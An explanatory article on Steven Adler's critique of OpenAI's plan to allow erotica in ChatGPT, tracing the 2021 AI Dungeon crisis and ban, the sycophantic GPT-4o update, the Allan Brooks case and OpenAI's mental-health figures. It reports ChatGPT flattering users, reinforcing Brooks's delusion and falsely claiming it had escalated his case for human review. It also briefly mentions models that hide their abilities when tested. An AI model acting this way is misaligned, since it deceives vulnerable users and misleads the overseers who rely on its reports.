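# Steven Adler's critique of OpenAI's plan to allow erotica in ChatGPT

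## Why OpenAI banned erotic uses of its models in 2021

On 14 October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for adults who had verified their age. Fortune (2025) reported that the plan drew more backlash than Altman had expected. Two weeks later Steven Adler, a former head of product safety at OpenAI, argued in The New York Times that the company should first prove it had dealt with the mental-health problems of some ChatGPT users. Adler's authority comes partly from having run the team involved when OpenAI banned erotic uses of its models in 2021.

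Adler joined OpenAI in December 2020, when about 180 people worked there. In *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*, a May 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he described four jobs he held at the company. He began in product safety, deciding with other teams which uses of the models to permit, how to spot violations and how to respond to them. He then led the deployment of GPT-4, from shortly before its training ended until the first approvals for early use. Next he moved to the governance team, where he and a colleague, Rosie Campbell, ran the tests for dangerous capabilities. His last job was research on AI agents and on preparing for artificial general intelligence. He left in late 2024. When he announced his departure in January 2025, he wrote that he was "pretty terrified by the pace of AI development" (Nolan, 2025, *Another OpenAI researcher quits*).

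Since then Adler has written a newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*. His posts from April to August 2025 include a proposal for a minimum testing period for the most advanced models and a test of whether OpenAI had really stopped ChatGPT from flattering its users. He also joined eleven other former employees in filing a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, in which they argued that OpenAI's nonprofit should keep control of the company. So he was already a public critic when he wrote the op-ed, though Nathan Labenz, who interviewed him for The Cognitive Revolution, found him even-handed and at times charitable towards his old employer.

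### GPT-3 and AI Dungeon

In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, OpenAI sold developers access to GPT-3, a language model that continues whatever text it receives. Developers used it through an API, an interface between programs. Their apps sent text to OpenAI and showed the model's continuation to users. Until November 2021, developers had to join a waiting list. OpenAI (2021) also described reviewing apps before they went live and monitoring them for misuse.

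According to Adler, OpenAI had no content policy when he arrived. It had a list of uses that it banned or allowed only under certain conditions. Most of these rules were obvious, such as the ban on illegal surveillance, and OpenAI had not yet decided how much erotica or violence to allow. It also had an early content filter, which scored text for how likely it was to break the rules. Developers had to run the model's output through the filter themselves and request a new continuation when the first one failed. Adler remembered the filter as "really, really inaccurate", though it was the best OpenAI had. One of his first projects was to reset the scores at which it flagged text.

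AI Dungeon was among the best-known products built on GPT-3. Nick Walton made it as a hackathon project, and his Utah company, Latitude, launched it in late 2019. Utah Business reported that it had a million players within about six weeks. The game works like Dungeons & Dragons, with the model as dungeon master. *Repetition and Defamiliarization in AI Dungeon and Project December* (Mitchell, 2021) describes how the player picks one of several ready-made worlds and gets an opening scene. The player then types an action, the model writes what happens next, and they continue in turns, without a script, for as long as the player likes. Walton told Utah Business that programmers of ordinary games start with nothing and add possibilities, whereas with AI "you start out with everything possible" and must work out the constraints.

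The game had a safe mode, which was on by default. When the magazine's reporter turned it off on a first play, a story about a princess saving her kingdom became sexually graphic almost at once. In February 2021, Walton said that Latitude was working on the amount of pornographic material but did not intend to police what players did in their own stories.

### The crisis of spring 2021

This arrangement ended over sexual content involving children. Accounts differ on who raised the problem. In *OpenAI and Filters*, a later apology to AI Dungeon players, Latitude wrote that it learned early in 2021 that players were publishing such stories and that it raised the matter with OpenAI itself. TechSpot reported at the time that OpenAI disliked what it saw and asked Latitude to act immediately. Adler credits his own team with the discovery. In a 2025 interview with WIRED, summarised in GMX's *Former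 OpenAI product safety lead concerned about ChatGPT introducing erotic content*, he recalled an "uncomfortable amount" of traffic turning into sexual fantasies. These accounts may all be partly true, since Latitude could see its players' published stories and OpenAI could see the traffic to its model.

By Latitude's account, OpenAI changed its policy to prohibit content depicting the sexual exploitation of children, and Latitude agreed with the change. OpenAI then let Latitude choose between building its own filters in a very short time and adopting OpenAI's, which would also have blocked ordinary sex and fantasy violence. Latitude built its own, believing that OpenAI might otherwise cut it off. Altman said publicly, "This is not the future for AI that any of us want."

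Latitude switched on a test version of the filter on 26 April without telling anyone. Players began to see an error message mid-story and worked out for themselves what triggered it. The filter misfired badly, stopping one player who mentioned an eight-year-old laptop. Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* reports another player's account that it would not let a mother character hug her children goodbye. The first version also issued bans automatically, so some players were banned by mistake.

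Latitude's explanation in a blog post the next day made things worse by disclosing that staff would review flagged stories, including private ones. If a flag looked correct, a reviewer might go on to read the same player's other stories. Many players who accepted the rule about children objected to these reviews. They pushed the game's rating in Google's app store from as high as 4.8 to 2.6, and the moderators of an unofficial chat server temporarily closed it so they could sleep. Thousands signed up to follow NovelAI, a rival still in development that used an open-source model outside OpenAI's control. Latitude gave up manual review in August 2021 and has since changed its main AI supplier.

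Some of the players who lost their accounts had not written the offending text. AI Dungeon's model continued stories based on patterns in its training text, which came from two sources. OpenAI had trained the base model on a very large general collection, and Latitude had then fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on a smaller set of adventure stories so that it would write in that style. Players found unsafe material in Latitude's set. Latitude removed it and trained a new model, but by its own account then found that the base model contained such material too. An innocent opening could therefore still lead to a forbidden theme, and the automatic system could punish the player for it. Latitude had an interest in sharing the blame with OpenAI, but TechSpot had reported something similar in 2021. It said the themes appeared soon after the switch to GPT-3 and came less from players trying to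 produce them than from the wider range of text used to train the new model. According to a retelling by the anti-pornography group Fight the New Drug, Adler also wrote in his op-ed that users started some of the scenes and the AI started others.

### Where "more than 30 percent" comes from

Adler also wrote in the op-ed that more than 30 percent of players' conversations in the game were explicitly lewd. The figure traces back to *Leak in AI Dungeon made all stories publicly accessible* (2021), an analysis by an engineer who used the name AetherDevSecOps and had helped write the game's chat-server bot. On 18 April 2021 the engineer found a flaw that let anyone download unpublished stories in bulk, collected some as proof, reported the flaw and published aggregate figures ten days later. Latitude confirmed in *2021 API Vulnerability* that the engineer had entered its systems between 15 and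 19 April.

The engineer started with all of the roughly 343,000 adventures created over four days, then removed multiplayer games, copied adventures, opening prompts, anything beyond a player's fifth adventure, and all text written by the AI. That left about 188,000 adventures, with 3.9 million actions typed by players. An adventure counted as explicit if any action contained a word from a list of words with only a lewd use, and 31.4% did. A broader class, 46.3% of adventures, also included those with listed words that had both lewd and innocent uses but were still unsuitable for work.

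The engineer reasonably called both figures lower bounds because the word list was incomplete, but one listed word was enough to mark a whole adventure, so the figures do not measure the share of play that was sexual. Vice overstated the data when it reported that roughly half of the game's content was porn, since the 46.3% includes the ambiguous words. The data also leaves out the AI's side of the stories, so it cannot show who steered them. It does not separate stories about children from stories about adults, and it covers only four days of one customer's game, not other uses of GPT-3. Adler's number is sound evidence that erotic use was common in AI Dungeon, but it does not support his larger worry about vulnerable users, because this kind of word count cannot show whether anyone was lonely, unwell or attached to the software.

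### The ban of November 2021

The general ban came almost seven months after the crisis. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) lists a new section called "Content guidelines" among its past changes, dated 15 November 2021. OpenAI announced the section three days later, in the post that ended the waiting list for GPT-3. The guidelines prohibited nine categories of content, including hate, self-harm, spam and malware. The "adult" category covered "content meant to arouse sexual excitement, such as the description of sexual activity" and the promotion of sexual services, but exempted sex education and wellness.

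This rule was much wider than the one OpenAI had pressed on Latitude in April. None of the nine categories deals specifically with minors, and the adult category covers any erotic story about consenting adults. Latitude had told its players they could keep such stories, promising in an April blog post quoted by TechSpot to continue supporting "consensual adult content".

In announcing the wider rule, OpenAI wrote that it was prohibiting some types of content, such as adult content, because its system could not yet "reliably discern harmful from acceptable use". It added that it intended to allow acceptable uses in some categories as the system improved. In the announcement, OpenAI did not mention attachment or mental health in connection with erotica.

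Adler remembers the reasons for the ban differently. In his op-ed, which Tangermann quoted at some length in *Former OpenAI Insider Says It's Failed Its Users*, Adler wrote that erotica was not bad in itself but that there had been clear warning signs of "users' intense emotional attachment to AI chatbots". Volatile sexual exchanges seemed risky to him, especially for users who appeared to be struggling with their mental health. The reports on AI Dungeon from that time are about children, filters and privacy, and contain no sign that OpenAI had these concerns.

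Emotional attachment to chatbots did come up in 2021, but mostly in cases that didn't involve erotica. The clearest is Project December, a site where the game designer Jason Rohrer let people build their own chatbots on GPT-3. In July 2021 the San Francisco Chronicle published Jason Fagone's account of Joshua Barbeau, who had used the site to simulate his dead fiancée and talked to the simulation through the night. Nieman Storyboard's *The Simulation of Jessica* reprints the last chapter, in which the fiancée's sister worries that grieving people are fragile and asks what happens to them if the AI goes away. OpenAI ended Rohrer's access about six weeks later. According to Futurism's *OpenAI Shuts Down GPT-3 Bot Used To Emulate Dead Fiancée*, the company was concerned that people might train the bots to be racist or overtly sexual. Rohrer said OpenAI also feared that a bot might influence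 its users, for example by telling them to kill themselves. That is close to Adler's worry, but it is an angry customer's paraphrase, and nobody in the story connected the grief with erotica.

Two AI Dungeon players told Vice that they used explicit stories as a kind of therapy. One had come to the game from Replika, a companion chatbot, where he could be emotional without fear of judgement. The other had suffered sexual abuse as a child and used the game to deal with it. Both were describing a benefit that the game's filter had taken away, so their accounts are evidence of emotional use and perhaps of dependence, but not of harm.

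OpenAI's rules for developers give Adler more support. *Safety guidance*, a thread on the company's developer forum, quotes documentation that barred flirtatious, romantic and sexual chatbots and set a very high bar even for bots that offered general friendship. *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, another post on the forum, lists "individual distress", such as encouragement to self-harm, among the risks behind the chatbot rules. The documentation describes OpenAI approving chatbots one at a time, so it probably predates November 2022, when the company stopped requiring developers to register their applications. It is less certain that the documentation goes back to 2021. It does show that OpenAI treated companionship as a risky use of GPT-3, in rules separate from those on adult content.

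Replika may help explain the ban. Its maker, Luka, was an early GPT-3 customer that later moved to a smaller model, and The Decoder suggested that OpenAI's limits on sexual content could have been one reason for the move. In late 2025, The New York Times published an investigation of ChatGPT's effects on users, for which it interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The article referred to a "Replika-era ban on adult content", as quoted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. The phrase might mean that companion apps prompted the ban, or it might equally just indicate when the ban began.

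In May 2025, five months before Altman's announcement, Adler told The Cognitive Revolution that one question OpenAI faced in his early days there was the role of AI companions, relationships and light forms of therapy for people in emotional distress. He had no op-ed to defend yet, which makes the recollection more credible. But in the same interview he described erotica as a problem of where to draw lines, also made difficult by the lack of good classifiers (software that sorts text into permitted and forbidden). This is close to the reason OpenAI published in 2021. People inside the company probably had both worries, and OpenAI probably put only one of them in writing. But Adler is the only source for the claim that concern about attachment helped decide the matter.

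If the obstacle was detection, better filters were enough to lift the ban, as OpenAI had said they might be. But they would not address the risk of users becoming dependent on the chatbot, because a filter that separates legal from illegal sex scenes cannot detect dependence. Adler worked on two generations of better filters before he left product safety. He told Labenz that OpenAI had grown more permissive, partly because of such tools and partly because rivals already allowed the same things.

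## From the flattering ChatGPT update to Altman's announcement, 2025

On 12 February 2025, eight months before Altman's announcement, OpenAI relaxed its written rules on erotica in a new version of the Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave. It had raised the possibility in the first version, in May 2024, writing that it was exploring whether it could responsibly offer such material "in age-appropriate contexts", according to a passage that Slashdot reprinted from Ars Technica.

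In the February version, OpenAI (2025) named sexual content involving minors as the only thing its models must never produce. Erotica fell into a less restricted category, "sensitive content", which the models could write in appropriate contexts, such as scientific, historical, news and creative ones. The models could also rework explicit text that a user supplied.

ChatGPT was still not supposed to write explicit erotica on request. OpenAI gave the example of a user who asks for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train. The model could decline or write the story without explicit details. This is hard to reconcile with the exception for creative contexts, since a steamy story is creative writing. Users noticed the conflict, and in a later thread on OpenAI's forum, *The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No*, one of them asked for an age-verified "adult mode", which became the press's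 usual name for the planned setting. OpenAI wrote in February that many users and developers wanted a "grown-up mode" and that it was exploring one, though it ruled out sexual deepfakes and revenge porn.

OpenAI gave its reasons in a post, *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025). It argued that people should be able to explore, debate and create without arbitrary restrictions, and that no idea is off limits for discussion as long as the model does no significant harm to the user or others. OpenAI did not discuss the unreliable filters it had blamed in 2021, or the emotional attachment that Adler remembers.

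### The April update

In the same Model Spec, OpenAI wrote that the assistant should not say yes to everything "like a sycophant". Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong or unwell. Ten weeks later, on 25 April, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

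OpenAI trains ChatGPT partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some signals reflect whether an answer is correct or safe, others whether users like it, and the model's behaviour depends on the weight of each. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users can also favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believed that this signal and other changes, such as better use of memory and fresher data, had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the shift came from the ratings.

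The company's tests missed the problem for related reasons. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. It was researching emotional reliance, its term for attachment to the chatbot at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations, but had not made that work part of the release process. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But the test relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had just added to training, so it was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

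By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about a day. OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's personality as grounds for blocking its release. It also admitted that people were using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus.

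Simon Willison, a developer who follows AI behaviour closely, told Fortune (2025) that people might make serious life decisions based on advice meant only to make them feel good. The risk predated the April update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, report that Altman and other OpenAI leaders were getting puzzling emails in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Going back to an earlier GPT-4o could therefore fix only part of the problem.

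### Adler's studies of ChatGPT

Adler was not convinced that the rollback had worked. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, a newsletter post of 8 May 2025, he wrote that OpenAI had not run the right tests and so had not known that its model was disobeying the company's goals. OpenAI had admitted much the same six days earlier. To find out what a sycophancy test would have shown, Adler tested ChatGPT himself, and he described the results as "extremely weird". He concluded that "we're a long way from making AI behave", and worried that preventing misbehaviour might be far harder than the world can currently manage.

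Adler's second study, published in early October, examined one user, Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old small-business owner in Toronto with no history of mental illness. Brooks came to believe that he had discovered a revolutionary kind of mathematics and that the world's technological infrastructure was in imminent danger. His conversation with ChatGPT ran to more than a million words over 300 hours. In a review by psychiatrists and others, Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues write that the chatbot reassured him more than fifty times that the discovery was real. He stopped believing it after about three weeks, with help from Google's chatbot, Gemini. People often use the informal terms "chatbot psychosis" and "AI psychosis" for such episodes, in which delusions form or worsen during long chatbot conversations.

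With Brooks's permission, Adler reviewed the transcripts and ran them through classifiers that OpenAI had developed with MIT and released publicly earlier in the year. These programs check a chatbot's messages for qualities that can reinforce delusions. More than 85 percent of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks showed "unwavering agreement", and more than 90 percent affirmed that he was unique, Landymore reported in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*. Adler picked this conversation because it had gone badly, so the percentages do not show how common such exchanges are. They better support his narrower point that OpenAI already had tools that could have caught this one. Landymore noted that OpenAI had not said whether it was using them.

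When Brooks realised that ChatGPT had misled him, he demanded that it report itself to OpenAI. ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now" and later said that the session had been "marked for human review as a high-severity incident". Neither statement was true. ChatGPT could not start a human review or see whether any automatic system had flagged the conversation. Even Adler, who knew OpenAI's systems from working there, found the messages so convincing that he asked the company whether it had added such a feature. OpenAI confirmed that it had not, he told Nolan (2025) in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*.

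Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support staff, describing the psychological harm and enclosing excerpts. Their replies were largely generic and included advice on how to change the name ChatGPT used for him. According to Adler, nobody passed the case to the trust and safety team. OpenAI told Nolan that the conversation involved an earlier version of ChatGPT, and that the company had since improved how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, with advice from mental-health experts.

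Adler thought the problems were solvable. He wanted OpenAI to use its classifiers, staff its support team properly and encourage users to start fresh chats, since the company had acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI craziness mitigation efforts* lists two more of Adler's proposals: that ChatGPT should ask fewer follow-up questions and that companies should be honest about what their models can do.

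### Altman's posts of 14 and 15 October

Altman was also under pressure from users who missed the old ChatGPT. In August OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o with a new model, GPT-5, and many people protested that they had lost a friend or a romantic partner. 404 Media's *ChatGPT's Hail Mary* quotes one who wrote that an older model "was my only friend". Almost six thousand people signed a petition to keep GPT-4o. OpenAI brought it back, then began sending sensitive conversations to GPT-5, which annoyed the same users.

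Altman began his post of 14 October by writing that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" to be careful about mental health, and that this had made it less useful or enjoyable for many users without mental health problems. PinkNews' *ChatGPT erotica is coming, announces OpenAI boss* (2025) reprints most of the post. His explanation fits the changes OpenAI made during 2025, but not the 2021 ban on erotica, for which OpenAI had given a different reason.

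Altman then wrote that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and had "new tools", so it could safely relax the restrictions in most cases. This was his central claim, but he gave no evidence for it in the post. He did not name the tools, define a serious issue or say how many users had been affected. OpenAI first published figures on 27 October. Keegan, in *Sam Altman says OpenAI fixed ChatGPT's serious mental health issues*, pointed out that the company had announced a 120-day plan for new protections only about a month before the post. OpenAI may have finished the most important work first, but readers could not tell from the post whether it had.

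Altman next promised a more personable ChatGPT within weeks. It would act like a friend or answer in a very human way for users who wanted that, but "not because we are usage-maxxing", meaning that OpenAI was not trying to maximise the time people spent with it. He said the new version would behave more like what people had liked about GPT-4o. OpenAI had had to reverse that model's flattery in April, and users' affection for it was hard to separate from the attachment that worried critics.

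Last, Altman wrote that in December, as OpenAI extended its age checks, it would allow "even more, like erotica for verified adults". He based this on the principle of treating adult users like adults, and added in a separate post that users would not get erotica unless they asked for it.

The following day Altman defended the plan, writing that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and wanted boundaries like those society already sets with R-rated films. He argued that people's freedom to use AI as they want is an important part of OpenAI's mission (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*). He made exceptions for content that harms others and for minors, for whom OpenAI would put safety ahead of privacy and freedom. He also promised to treat users in a mental-health crisis "very differently" (Storyboard18, *OpenAI's Sam Altman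 clarifies "adult model" plans amid erotica backlash*). This last exception works only if OpenAI can recognise who is in crisis. When Brooks told the company in writing that he was in crisis, he received advice about settings.

### The case for allowing erotica

Altman's argument about adult freedom is strong for erotica itself. Adults can lawfully read and write sexual fiction. A restriction designed for people in crisis also applies to everyone else. Altman gave no numbers, but most users presumably have no serious mental-health problem, and they lose something when ChatGPT treats them as if they did.

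Privacy is another argument for the change, though Altman mentioned it only in connection with teenagers. To enforce a ban on erotica, a company has to inspect what people write in private, which upset many AI Dungeon players in 2021. The privacy gain from Altman's plan would have been limited, because OpenAI would still have had to look for signs of crisis, and some adults would have had to prove their age.

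Amanda Askell, a philosopher who works on AI alignment at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, offered a more useful defence. She wrote after the announcement that people wrongly conflate AI erotica with romantic relationships with AI, and that the relationships worried her more because they could leave users very vulnerable to the company that runs the model. 404 Media's *OpenAI Catches Up to AI Market Reality* quotes her post. If she is right, a single explicit story may be fairly harmless, and the riskier part of Altman's announcement was the chatbot that acts like a friend. But the two are hard to separate in a product that offers both.

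OpenAI also had a commercial reason to allow erotica. Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025) suggested that the change could help OpenAI sell subscriptions, and Elon Musk's company xAI already offered a sexualised companion. In August, Altman had told the video journalist Cleo Abram that OpenAI sometimes felt tempted by things that would "juice growth" but conflict with users' long-term interests. Asked for an example of one it had resisted, he said, "we haven't put a sex bot avatar in ChatGPT yet." The announcement did not strictly contradict him, since written erotica is not an avatar, but it gave critics reason to doubt that principle was OpenAI's only motive.

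### The first objections

The investor Mark Cuban replied to Altman on X that the plan would "backfire. Hard." He argued that no parent would trust the age checks and that families would move their children to other chatbots. Roytburg (2025), in *Mark Cuban warns that OpenAI's new plan to allow adults-only erotica*, quotes later posts in which Cuban insisted that the issue was not porn. He feared that children would develop "relationships" with a chatbot that could lead them in very personal directions. He was also unsure that the plan was safe for young adults, since "we just don't know yet how addictive LLMs can be".

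*Sam Altman wants to 'treat adults like adults'* (Nolan, 2025) reports OpenAI's response to the point about age checks. The company said it was building age prediction software, which estimates from an account's use whether its owner is under 18. If the software was unsure, ChatGPT would default to the version for minors, and adults could unlock the rest by proving their age. This design is cautious, but a teenager whom the software confidently mistook for an adult could still get through, and age checks don't protect vulnerable adults.

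Psychosis was a harder problem for Altman's plan. The psychiatrist Amandeep Jutla and his co-authors describe cases including that of Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old with bipolar and schizoaffective disorders. Taylor came to believe that he had met a conscious being inside OpenAI's software and that the company had killed it. ChatGPT at first appeared to encourage his anger, and police shot him dead in April 2025 when he reportedly charged at them with a knife. Better detection of distress might have helped someone like Taylor, whose illness was known and who had told ChatGPT about his violent plans. Brooks's case is more awkward for the plan because he had no psychiatric history. When he first opened ChatGPT, he would have counted among the users with "no mental health problems" for whom Altman wanted to relax the rules.

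Reports of this kind cannot show how often chatbots cause delusions. Nolan cited researchers' estimate of at least 17 reported cases across all chatbots, very few compared with ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users, though many cases may go unreported. Erotica played no part in what happened to Brooks. OpenAI regarded the effect of erotica on users' well-being as an open question and told The New York Times, in an article quoted by Slashdot, that it would consult a newly formed council of outside experts about it.

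## Adler's op-ed and the evidence OpenAI had published

The New York Times published Adler's op-ed on 28 October 2025, a day after OpenAI released its first figures on distress among ChatGPT users. Adler called the figures a "great first step", as Tangermann reported, but he did not think they settled whether Altman's claim was true.

### The argument

Adler objected to OpenAI lifting its ban on erotica based on Altman's unsupported claim about mental health, but he did not ask the company to keep the ban permanently. He wrote that if OpenAI had strong reason to believe it was ready, "it should show its work".

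As in his account of the 2021 ban, Adler was worried about unwell or emotionally attached users, not erotica itself. In *Moral hazard*, DT Next's shortened reprint of the op-ed, he wrote that his team had not wanted to police anyone's morals but had lacked the tools to manage erotica safely. So someone could accept everything Altman said about adult freedom and still agree with Adler.

OpenAI had not tested for sycophancy before its April update, though Adler pointed out that the risk had been known for years and that a check would have cost less than ten dollars in computing power. He wrote that ChatGPT kept drawing some users into mental-health crises even after OpenAI withdrew the update. He mentioned the deaths of a teenager whose family is suing OpenAI, a 35-year-old man attached to a ChatGPT persona (probably Alex Taylor, whom police shot), and a 14-year-old who used a rival service,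 Character.AI. All three died before OpenAI's autumn changes, so their deaths show how much is at stake but not whether the changes worked.

Adler believed that OpenAI wanted its products to be safe, and he blamed competition for the haste. In DT Next's version, his examples include xAI's delay in publishing its safety framework and Anthropic's softening of its safety commitments. He also wrote that Google DeepMind and OpenAI had apparently broken promises to release safety-test data before major launches. When he interviewed at OpenAI in 2020, its charter warned of a race that would leave no time for precautions. In early 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek made headlines, Altman welcomed the new competitor and promised to bring some releases forward. None of these examples concerns mental health or erotica. They make it plausible that OpenAI was hurrying in October but are not evidence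 that it was.

Adler's main remedy was for OpenAI to publish regular transparency reports on mental-health risks, perhaps every quarter, with the same figures each time so that outsiders could follow them. YouTube, Meta and Reddit already publish such reports on other kinds of safety. He admitted that the reports are imperfect. He thought laws might also be necessary, and that AI companies might have to slow down until the world had safety methods that "even nefarious groups can't bypass".

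Under this remedy, OpenAI would still produce its own figures. Adler had warned in an earlier newsletter post, which Raicu quotes in *About Chatbot Psychosis*, that AI companies tend to publish material that makes them look "on top of mental health impacts". A fixed schedule would help, because readers would notice if OpenAI skipped a bad quarter, but they still could not check how it had counted. In a paper for Georgetown Law (2025), Stephanie Nguyen, Erie Meyer and Samuel Levine, three former officials of US consumer-protection agencies, went further and called for independent audits, ideally by government agencies and at least open to their review.

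Adler ended the op-ed by contrasting mental-health harms, which are fairly visible and measurable, with deception by AI systems, which may be neither. He noted that some models can already tell when someone is testing them and hide their abilities. If AI companies want the public to trust them with more powerful technology, he wrote, "they must demonstrate they are trustworthy in managing risks today". A company that mishandles the easier problem gives people good reason to doubt it on the harder one. But success with distressed users, who leave evidence in their transcripts, would be a weak sign that OpenAI could catch a model that was hiding something.

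### OpenAI's study of 27 October

OpenAI published its figures in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). They concern a 3 October update to GPT-5, ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI released the update eleven days before Altman's post, so he had some basis for his claim, though he had not shown it.

The company had written detailed guides to how the model should and should not reply in sensitive conversations involving psychosis or mania, suicide or self-harm, or emotional reliance. A reply that falls short of the guides is an undesired response. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary-care doctors contributed, some by writing ideal answers and others by rating the model's replies or giving advice. OpenAI then trained the model further and measured the results in live traffic, clinicians' reviews and automated tests.

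| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide or self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users showing signs in a given week | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Messages showing signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in undesired responses in live traffic | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in undesired responses compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | 39% (677 responses) | 52% (630) | 42% (507) |
| Automated score, old GPT-5 to new | 27% to 92% | 77% to 91% | 50% to 97% |

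The first two rows give prevalence, the share of users or messages that show a sign of distress in a given period. The percentages are small, but Altman had said ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* calculated that this meant about 560,000 people a week with signs of psychosis or mania, 1.2 million with signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 1.2 million with heightened attachment. Some people fall into more than one group, so the three numbers cannot be added to get a total.

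OpenAI gave only relative changes for live traffic. A 65% fall could mean that undesired responses went from 50 in every 100 sensitive replies to about 18, or from 2 to fewer than 1. Without the actual rates, nobody outside the company can estimate how many people still received an undesired response.

The clinicians found smaller improvements, although they were comparing the new model with GPT-4o, which OpenAI had had to fix for flattery. They were judging particularly difficult cases, which may explain the difference. They agreed with one another 71–77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. That is probably much better than chance, since two people who each approved half the replies at random would agree 50% of the time, but it also shows that judging a reply is still partly a matter of opinion.

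In one of OpenAI's own examples, a user tells ChatGPT that he prefers talking to AIs like it over real people. The new model tells him that it cannot replace people, then asks what makes talking to it feel easier. Platformer objected that the question invites someone who may be growing dependent on the chatbot to compliment it and keep talking.

The automated tests produced the most dramatic results. Each used more than 1,000 difficult conversations, and a language model graded the replies. Mowshowitz, in *AI craziness mitigation efforts*, suspected that the jump from 27% to 92% came partly from training the model too closely to the test. A more innocent explanation is the choice of test cases. OpenAI wrote in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that it had built these tests around cases its existing models were not yet handling well. A test made of a model's known failures makes that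 model look worse than it usually is, and a new model can score higher simply because it fails on different cases. The improvement may be real, but ordinary users would not have seen a change of that size, and OpenAI warned that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

OpenAI also reported that its latest models were over 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations, a known weak point of its safeguards. But the published comparison covers requests for instructions on self-harm or suicide, not delusions that grow over weeks, as Allan Brooks's did.

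The study has no separate result for sexual conversations, but the addendum includes some tests of sexual content. For example, the share of replies without banned content rose from 78.5% to 91.0% on sexual exploitation and from 90.6% to 95.9% on sexual content involving minors. These tests check whether the model produces material that OpenAI forbids, whereas adult mode would have allowed ordinary erotica. They cannot show how someone in distress would fare in a sexual conversation that followed all the rules.

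### Why fewer bad replies may not mean less harm

Adler's complaint about the figures was that OpenAI had published them "without comparison to rates from the past few months". The company had compared the model's behaviour before and after the update, but it gave the prevalence of distress for only one period. A simple formula shows why both matter:

harmful exchanges = users × share of users in distress × rate of undesired responses

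Suppose a hypothetical chatbot has 100 million weekly users, and 0.1% of them, or 100,000 people, are in distress. Each has one sensitive exchange a week, and the chatbot answers badly 20% of the time, which makes 20,000 harmful exchanges a week. If the company cuts the rate of bad answers by 65%, from 20% to 7%, the total falls to 7,000. But if the share of users in distress then rises to 0.286%, about 2.9 times its original level, the total returns to 20,000. A fivefold rise would cancel an 80% cut. If the chatbot also gained 50% more users, the share in distress would only have to reach 1.9 times its original level to cancel the 65% cut.

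Distress among ChatGPT's users is unlikely to have nearly tripled in the seven weeks between the two versions of GPT-5, so the update probably did reduce the number of bad exchanges. The missing figures matter more for Altman's next planned changes, which would make ChatGPT act more like a friend and write erotica on request. If those changes made many more people dependent on ChatGPT, OpenAI could report steadily better replies while the number of people in trouble rose.

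The formula leaves things out, some of which favour OpenAI. It treats distress as something users bring with them, but in Brooks's case the chatbot's replies seem to have helped create it, so better replies might also reduce the share of users in distress. But Mowshowitz pointed out that the new behaviour often starts only after some of the damage has happened. He also doubted that a reply that complied with OpenAI's guides was necessarily the most helpful one. OpenAI counted compliant replies but published nothing on what happened to the people who received them.

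### Objections to Adler's demand

In his interview with WIRED, Adler conceded that OpenAI may have fixed the problem. This does little to weaken his op-ed, which complained that the public had only the company's word for it. It is harder to say whether people could learn much from the figures he wanted.

Distress is common in any large population, so a service with 800 million users will have many who are unwell, whatever the company does. Platformer quoted survey figures from the National Alliance on Mental Illness showing that nearly a quarter of Americans have a mental illness in a given year, and that 12.6% of those aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. Mowshowitz thought OpenAI's numbers looked too low compared with such rates. He estimated the yearly rate of suicidality at around 5%, compared with OpenAI's 0.15% a week, and concluded that the company's tools were missing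 many cases, partly because many people never mention such thoughts to ChatGPT.

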